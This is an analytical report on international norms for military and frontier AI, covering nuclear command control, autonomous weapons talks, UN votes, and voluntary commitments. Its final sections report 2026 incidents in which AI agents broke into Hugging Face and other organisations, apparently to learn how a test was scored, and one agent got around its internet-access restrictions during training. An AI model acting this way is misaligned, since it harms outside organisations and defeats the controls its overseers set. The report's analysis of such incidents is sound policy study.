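Liao also expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on what the machine recommends. If e is the chance that the system wrongly recommends a launch in a crisis, and r is the chance that the president rejects a wrong recommendation, the chance of a mistaken launch is

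e(1 − r)

Suppose e, the chance of a wrong recommendation, is 1 in 100. A president who rejects nine out of ten wrong recommendations lowers the risk of acting on one to 1 in 1,000, while a president who rejects one in ten leaves it at 9 in 1,000. A human makes the decision in both cases, so both satisfy the 2024 wording. How often a president rejects wrong recommendations depends on whether they have the time, independent information and confidence to disagree.

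### AI models in simulated crises

If leaders rely on advice from AI, it matters what the AI would recommend. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model announced what it meant to do and then separately chose its actual move from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

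In 20 of Payne's 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield. Attacks with strategic weapons were rare. Each game had two players and many turns, so the 95 per cent figure is not the chance that a model will recommend a nuclear strike when asked, although the press has often presented it as evidence that AI chooses nuclear war.

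Other findings raise more concern about using AI to advise leaders. No model gave way to its opponent, even when losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to make concessions. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, as a real adviser would.

The results are weak evidence of how often a real system would give such advice, because there were few games and the scenarios set two rivals against each other with a great deal at stake. The game also imitated accidents by sometimes making a move more severe than the model had chosen. Pauly's human players in Cold War games were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons, but they played different games, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of replacing people with AI. Payne argues that such simulations are useful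 only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. His study is a good reason to test any model, including under time pressure, before using it to brief a president.

### A promise that outsiders cannot check

States design nuclear command systems to be isolated and opaque for a sound reason, since an inspector who learned how a launch order travels might also learn how to block it. A government that opened its system to prove that humans were in charge could therefore weaken its ability to retaliate. The demonstration would also prove little, because technicians could change the software the next day. Published policies of the kind the Assembly requested would show a government's stated intentions, which its critics could quote.

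The detection probability q is therefore close to zero, but states may keep the rule anyway, for reasons that don't depend on anyone watching:

- A machine that can launch missiles without the president takes power away from the president.
- If the machine made a mistake, the enemy's retaliation would fall on the country that had built it, whether or not anybody had noticed the violation beforehand.
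- Armed forces have spent decades training crews to launch only on an authenticated order from a person.

The second reason changes the earlier game, whose formula assumed that a hidden violation benefits the violator until someone discovers it. If the risk of an accident outweighs the military advantage, B is negative and a government has reason to comply even if it feels no reluctance.

B could become positive for a government that expected an attack to kill its leaders before they could respond. Such a government would have a strong reason to arrange for retaliation without them.

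### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles could reach their command posts within minutes. They responded by building Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the end of the arms race.

Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. The system would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it found explosions and could not make contact, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version, but seem to have decided against it.

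Perimeter would probably satisfy the 2024 wording, because the officers in the bunker had to act. But they would have known little beyond what the system showed them, and would have had no superior left to consult. One could argue that even the fully automatic version kept humans in control, because the leaders made the decision when they switched it on. None of the four versions of the rule specifies whether a decision made in advance, on conditions that a machine will check, counts as a human decision. Eisenhower's advance permission to his commanders raised a similar question, but a commander can at least notice that something about the situation is wrong.

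Perimeter is also a hard case because it may have made war by mistake less likely. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate is under pressure to launch as soon as a warning arrives, but one who trusts that retaliation will follow regardless can wait to see whether the warning is real. If Perimeter did reduce that pressure, a strict ban on automation might increase the danger from false alarms. But this argument depends on the sensors working. If an error had occurred after the leaders switched the system on, the officers in the bunker would have been the last safeguard.

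The Soviet Union kept Perimeter so secret that most Americans heard of it only in 1993, from the nuclear expert Bruce Blair. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still existed. Outsiders cannot tell what part software plays in it today. Russia was not a party to the 2022 or 2024 statements.

### Sisson and Jiang's proposals

In September 2026, the American researcher Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and the Chinese researcher Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed ways to make the principle more precise. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their recommendations.

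Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and on AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson similarly proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. None of the four versions of the rule clearly covers AI attacks on command systems. Even if both presidents kept firm control over their own weapons, an AI system could malfunction or exceed its instructions and break into a rival's command network, and the rival might have only minutes to work out whether it was under attack.

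Jiang also calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The Shenzhen understanding has this weakness. A useful definition would have to settle, for example, whether advance authorisation counts as human control and whether the person deciding must have a source of information other than the machine.

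His third proposal is a military hotline for incidents involving AI. If one country's defensive software responded to suspicious activity in a way that looked like an attack, its government could explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. This would help with false alarms only if the rival believed the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation.

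Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline between the United States and China, because Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. An AI incident could be over long before then, so a hotline would probably need officers with standing permission to share basic facts.

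Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Lora Saalman of SIPRI regards human control of nuclear decisions as an important point of agreement between the two countries, but sees signs that both are building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems.

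## Norms on autonomous weapons and other military AI

Few leaders could gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, but drones that choose their own targets can be very useful to an army. They can continue an attack after jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, and they reduce the need for trained pilots, who are scarce. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014, and most now want a treaty. The United States and Russia, which are both developing such weapons, oppose one.

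### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering a type of weapon such as mines or blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block any proposal.

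Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, notes that the convention has produced no new law restricting a weapon in 30 years. A protocol added in 2003 deals with explosives left behind after a war. States that wanted bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated them outside the convention. The largest military powers have not joined those treaties, which is why some governments defend the convention's consensus rule. Singapore's delegate argued in September 2026 that a treaty without the states most able to build autonomous weapons would hardly be effective.

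Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has done most of the work on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that much of this work has been about definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons". Most states wanted to drop "lethal", because the same weapon might kill a soldier, injure him or only destroy his truck.

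States also disagreed about whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should require it to identify a target as well as select and attack it. India, Japan and Singapore said it should, since a looser definition might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand and Britain said that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could exclude weapons that ought to be covered. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) kept all three verbs, though the group changed the text again before adopting it.

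By 2025 most states had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law of war already implies such control. The United States regarded control as a useful way to comply with the law, but not as a legal requirement. If Austria is right, a state that fields a weapon without human control is already breaking the law, whereas on the American view it breaks the law only if it uses the weapon unlawfully, for example in an indiscriminate attack.

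### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted a non-binding set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that the law of war applies, requires control and human judgment, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

Several governments thought consensus had required large concessions. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the final version had lost its references to reliable, predictable and traceable weapons. Austria blamed last-minute changes by "a few delegations". RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026) names the United States and Russia, reporting that their delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check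 AI-preselected targets before a strike.

That requirement would have drawn a fairly clear line. What remains is more flexible, because people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", as Italy's delegate put it. An officer who approves each target clearly exercises control, but a commander who only chooses the area and time limit and lets the drone find its own targets could claim to exercise it indirectly.

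### The November review conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

Russia held up the opening by refusing to adopt the agenda, which it could do alone under the consensus rule. It objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Another United Nations transcript shows that at the preparatory meeting Russia had accused such observers of making "accusatory, politicized statements" against member states. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state backed the Russian demand.

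The conference ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Turkish broadcaster Anews quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as telling reporters that a binding treaty was "still open; it's not closed". Campaigners called the mandate watered down.

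Both descriptions are fair. For the first time, the parties have agreed to produce an instrument rather than only discuss what it might contain. But the experts also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

### The case against a treaty

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control should take, which would let each government set the standard by which others judged it.

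The American delegation praised the experts' text but asked for more time to work out in detail how existing law applies and when a state must repeat its legal review of a weapon it has modified. It also suggested that states voluntarily describe their own practice. The concern about detail is reasonable, because a rule that suits a drone hunting people in a town would not suit a ship's defences, which may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. It is less clear why this work should take five years or why the result should be non-binding.

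India warned against stigmatising a new technology and noted that states face different threats. China's position has been less clear, and a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* calls it "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described them as weapons that, among other things, cannot be switched off once started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would change very little.

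### The case for a treaty

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Unlike someone firing a rifle, who knows roughly where the bullet will go, someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains. The ICRC argues that this makes it difficult to comply with the law of war, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

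Austria responded to the claim that existing law is enough by arguing that, without common rules, countries will each interpret that law for themselves and apply it less well. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other campaign groups add that machines may make it harder to hold anyone responsible for unlawful killings.

Support has grown quickly. In September 2025, a group of 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. By August 2026, 66 parties and more than 70 states in all had said so, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The coalition says more than 95 countries supported a treaty at the November conference.

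Such counts can hide disagreement over whether rules should be legally binding. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among the countries seeking binding rules, whereas Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The two countries' earlier statements may explain the confusion. Both had joined the 42 parties' statement, which left open whether the instrument should be binding, and France said in September that it was willing to compromise on the mandate.

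### 163 votes

Supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of the great powers. Its resolutions aren't binding, but they show how opinion has moved. The votes in the table come from the full Assembly or from its First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Year and body | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request | United States |
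|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views | For |
| 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Two days of consultations | For |
| 2025, Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finish the draft, with a view to negotiations | Against |
| 2026, committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations | Against |

Support has stayed almost level while the request has become more demanding. Over 80 per cent of the UN's members (163 states) now back negotiations, far more than the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm cascade to begin. But many of these states have no prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons, so they give up little by voting in favour. The states that voted against in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained.

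The United States changed its vote between 2024 and 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the new administration and rising international tension probably explain much of the change. After supporting the norm's development for two years, the US government withdrew its support without having to leave a treaty or give notice.

### Voluntary declarations and summits

The United States once led efforts to set voluntary rules. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states, not including China and Russia, had endorsed by late 2024. Endorsing governments say they will review the legality of new weapons, test them, train the people who use them, and make sure someone can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the United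 States removed it before other states signed up.

A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same month. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action there. The organisers had not invited Russia, and Israel attended but did not sign. A similar number of countries supported a more practical "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did so.

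The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also took the subject to the General Assembly. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted their resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The resolution only arranged for states to exchange views on military AI, at a meeting that Bruun and colleagues say was to last three days in June 2026. The United States was therefore objecting less to any particular limit on its forces than to the centralised control it feared such talks could bring.

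The record of the summits suggests that making rules voluntary, and so easier to accept, may not be enough to win over the major powers. The number of supporters fell by almost half between Seoul and A Coruña, even though the principles were still voluntary. Worsening relations between Washington and its allies probably contributed more to the drop than the wording did.

### One drone with two settings

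Changing a few lines of code may be enough to remove the human operator from a drone strike. Suppose a drone's camera sends pictures to a program trained to recognise tanks, and the program estimates that a shape is 90 per cent likely to be a tank. In one setting, the drone sends the picture to an operator and attacks only if she approves. In the other, it automatically attacks any shape that scores above 85 per cent.

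The software must also specify what the drone does when jamming cuts the link. Turning back wastes an expensive flight, but if the drone carries on, nobody approves the strike. A government could truthfully say that its operators approve every target "in normal operation" even if it has set its drones to attack without approval whenever they lose contact, which in a heavily jammed area might be most of the time.

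Enemies in wartime sometimes have better evidence than an inspector would, because they can recover crashed drones and study the electronics. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer. This is one side's claim about the other's weapon, and it concerns what the drone can do, not whether an operator approved any particular attack.

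Limits on military AI therefore depend largely on national rules. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the department can waive parts of it or rewrite it.

### Reported use in 2025 and 2026

Reports of fully autonomous attacks are hard to confirm. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in some conflicts, though the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) adds that they are not yet widespread. Experts cited by the German news agency DPA in November 2026 said there was no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use, but Brazil's delegate in Geneva said autonomous weapons were already in use. These accounts differ partly because definitions differ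 and partly because outsiders can rarely tell how much a person was involved.

Ukraine provides the clearest evidence of partial autonomy. Many of its drones can lock on to a target that a pilot has chosen and steer themselves for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is worst. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

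These figures show why armies want autonomy, but they also suggest that armies can get much of the benefit while keeping human approval, since the pilot still picks the target. Ukrainian operators increasingly give tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one by hand. RBC-Ukraine reports that manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while people continue to decide on strikes. It will be harder for people to keep making those decisions if one operator has to supervise dozens of attack drones at once.

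AI has also changed how armies find targets for ordinary weapons. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The actual review time could have been much longer for fixed sites such as air bases, many of which planners had probably studied long before the war, and much shorter for targets found that day. Under most definitions, a bomb dropped on a target that a person has approved is not an autonomous weapon, however brief the review.

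### Public attitudes

Campaigners often argue that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, which the law of war mentions as a source of protection where treaties have gaps. Polls partly support this claim. In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent opposed such weapons and 26 per cent favoured them. An Ipsos survey of 28 countries, commissioned by campaigners and published in 2021, found 61 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour. About two-thirds of those opposed said machines should not be allowed to kill.

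Experiments suggest that this opposition depends on the circumstances. Michael Horowitz (2016) randomly varied what he told Americans about autonomous weapons. Those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too. Support for using them also rose among people told that the weapons would protect American soldiers.

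Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024) tested which objections to autonomous weapons mattered most to Americans. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed that these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Many people who tell pollsters that machines should never kill might therefore accept autonomous weapons that made fewer mistakes than weapons under human control.

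The results resemble those on nuclear weapons, where support also rose with effectiveness. Both sets of results are limited because survey respondents are not responsible for a real decision. Most of the experiments on autonomous weapons used American participants, and the experiments measure opinions about a weapon few people have seen. A well-publicised massacre by a malfunctioning drone could quickly harden attitudes against such weapons.

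### Anthropic and the Defense Department

An AI company can try to limit how a government uses its products. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which later renamed itself the Department of War, awarded the American AI company Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The military used Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

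In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". His officials said they had no interest in the two forbidden uses, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

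Anthropic refused to drop the limits by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. That night its rival OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, though OpenAI said it contained similar principles, including human responsibility for the use of force. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

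The department had a fair argument that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons when no treaty bans them and the department writes its own directive. A later administration could decide it wants fully autonomous weapons, and the contract would allow them.

A supplier's rule can restrain a government only if the government cannot replace the supplier, and here a competitor was ready within hours. A company also cannot easily see what a customer does on a classified network. According to press reports, American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran that began the day after Trump's order. The military evidently could not remove Claude overnight, which gave Anthropic some leverage, but only until the military could replace it.

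Like whistleblowing, the dispute revealed information that would normally have stayed private, in this case contract terms that officials would have settled among themselves. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Foreign governments learned that the Pentagon wanted to keep its options open, but they still could not tell how it would use them.

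## Norms on the development of advanced AI

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a customer may use a finished model. Governments have even fewer rules about which models companies may build. No treaty limits the training of advanced AI, so any general restraint would have to come from a norm. Diplomats, scientists and company leaders have proposed several norms since 2023, but most apply to companies, and hardly any would require a government to stop doing anything.

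### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They promised to work together to understand the risks but did not agree to any limits, so the declaration contained almost nothing that a signatory could breach.

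The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, led to more definite promises, but from companies. Sixteen developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Taken literally, this is a rule against building dangerous models, but each company chose its own level and judged its own compliance, and the only penalty for a breach was criticism. Some companies had published nothing by the agreed deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, and suffered no obvious harm. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration on AI.

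### Red lines and the pace of development

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to back the agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Their examples included controlling nuclear weapons and making copies of itself without permission. The call is not binding, and it leaves governments to choose the red lines and the penalties. With weeks left before the deadline, governments have reached no such agreement. The American and Chinese statements on human control of nuclear and other military decisions come closest, but they concern the use of AI rather than its development.

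A ban on AI that copies itself draws the kind of conspicuous line that Schelling thought easiest to keep. But it is harder to apply than a ban on poison gas, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, concerned the speed of AI development. It was not binding, but critics can quote it against anyone who signed.

Dario Amodei took up the same theme in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied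 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

Nobody could fine Anthropic or OpenAI for breaking the promise about evaluators. But people who work inside a company are well placed to notice when it breaks its other promises, so the commitment could make violations of any of them more likely to be detected. Coordinating the pace is harder. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break American competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission. President Trump showed little sign of wanting to give it. Within two days of the essay, Axios reported that he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

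### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

A company that ignored the accord might still face a penalty. The same administration had cut off Anthropic's federal business in February over a contract dispute, so executives know that displeasing the president can be expensive. But the penalty would depend much more on what the president cared about at the time than on what the accord requires.

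The accord is also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because large companies already have internal controls and auditors. A company could pass every audit and still train the most powerful model it could afford. The American government did not promise to limit what its companies build, and no foreign company signed.

### Holding back only if rivals do

Many developers and governments say they would slow down if their rivals did. These promises can fail even when everyone means them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company assigns a value of 4 to a general slowdown, 3 to racing while all its rivals slow down, 2 to everyone racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. For simplicity, assume that either all the rivals slow down or none do, and let p be the chance that they do. Slowing down is then worth 4p, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. Slowing down is the better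 choice only if p is greater than two-thirds.

That condition is hard to meet in an industry with many competitors. If the company has five rivals and one defector is enough to spoil the slowdown, then even a 90 per cent chance that each rival will hold back, independently of the others, gives only a 59 per cent chance that all five will. The company therefore races, and so do the others, although all of them would have preferred a general slowdown. Evidence about what rivals are doing would help, which is one reason people are interested in verifying large training runs.

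Evidence would not be enough if a company or a state preferred to race whatever its rivals did. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would still be the better choice when p was 1, and only a penalty or the racer's own reluctance could prevent it. Trump talks about AI in roughly this way. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying in September that the United States led China by "at least a year", and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A country that mainly wants to keep its lead has little reason to hold back in exchange for its rivals doing the same.

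### Anthropic's pledge

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what its rivals did. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

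The change is defensible. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace, and the world may be no safer. But if every company adopted the same condition, it could restrain at most one of them, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. It would restrain nobody in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

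The new policy took effect three days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within a week, Anthropic had loosened a promise about how it built models but kept one about how a customer used them. It lost government business by refusing the Pentagon, and OpenAI was ready to take that business. So companies do not always abandon their promises under competition. Anthropic may have thought that it could survive losing a customer but not a long pause in development.

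### The training pauses of 2026

Later that year both companies did stop some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In July OpenAI discovered that a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also had to explain break-ins, and at the end of August it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier types of training for several weeks.

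OpenAI's next pause was broader and came after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September. The company said it would pause all other training and use involving tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October.

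These decisions are evidence against the view that no developer will ever hold back unless its rivals do, but they are weaker evidence of a norm. Each company stopped after losing control of its own systems and decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Like an airline that grounds its aircraft after a crash, the companies were responding to a safety failure, not accepting a limit on how fast anyone may build new systems. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had good reasons to stop even if nobody had expected them to, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation.

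Something closer to a norm may be forming around disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what their agents had done, and OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. Finnemore and Sikkink would look for embarrassed explanations after a breach as evidence of a norm, and the companies have offered many. Governments have offered none for allowing rapid development, which suggests they don't yet think they owe one.

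### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States rejects international rules on AI in principle. In 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026, 117 states voted for the panel, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Newsday reports that Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

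Trump repeated the position in Shenzhen in November, when he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In the same remarks, VOA reports, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Mint notes that he also said he and Xi both wanted regulations, so he seems to object to rules that other countries help to write rather than to all limits.

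Washington is much more willing to use capability control. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These measures may slow China, but they do not limit what American companies build.

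China's president, Xi Jinping, told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the UN Security Council in September, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

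Each position suits the country that holds it. The United States leads in AI and does not want rules that might weaken its lead. China is behind and gains from rules that give other countries access to the technology. China's resolution on AI cooperation, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024 with the support of 140 countries, urged help for developing countries that want to use AI. China is less enthusiastic about slowing AI development. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that China suspects American calls for a slower pace could be used to hold back Chinese developers. Neither government has offered to limit its own most advanced training runs.

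### A divided committee

In late November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions on 25 November. Russian media reported 42 abstentions, and Russia's UN mission, quoted in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), dated the vote to 24 November. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and the EU opposed the draft.

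A month earlier, 163 states had voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Half as many voted for the Russian draft, but it contained no limits on advanced AI, so the vote does not measure support for them. The draft dealt only with non-military AI, affirmed the UN's role in discussing it, and supported the scientific panel and the global dialogue. Its sponsors also wanted to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising the technology.

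Many opponents objected to how Russia had handled the text. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text tried to influence another UN process before states had discussed the substance. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Washington's European allies had backed the panel in February, so their votes in November probably reflected distrust of this text and its sponsor. The American vote was more consistent with the country's general refusal to let the UN govern AI. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

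### When nobody gave the order

A norm that relies on state intent works by influencing what governments decide, so it cannot directly prevent an act that nobody decided on. AI agents committed several such acts in 2026.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had given its agents a test of their hacking skills. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations, the first in April, during tests that it had set up incorrectly. OpenAI also reported that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during training and evaluation in June. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain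 Unclear* (2026) notes that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI's explanation was easy to believe. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese investigators would have seen a skilled intrusion from American servers. They might have traced it to OpenAI, which supplies the American armed forces, and they would have known that senior American officials describe AI as a contest with China. The United States would have replied that the model had strayed from a test, but Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe it. American officials would have just as much trouble believing a Chinese company, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

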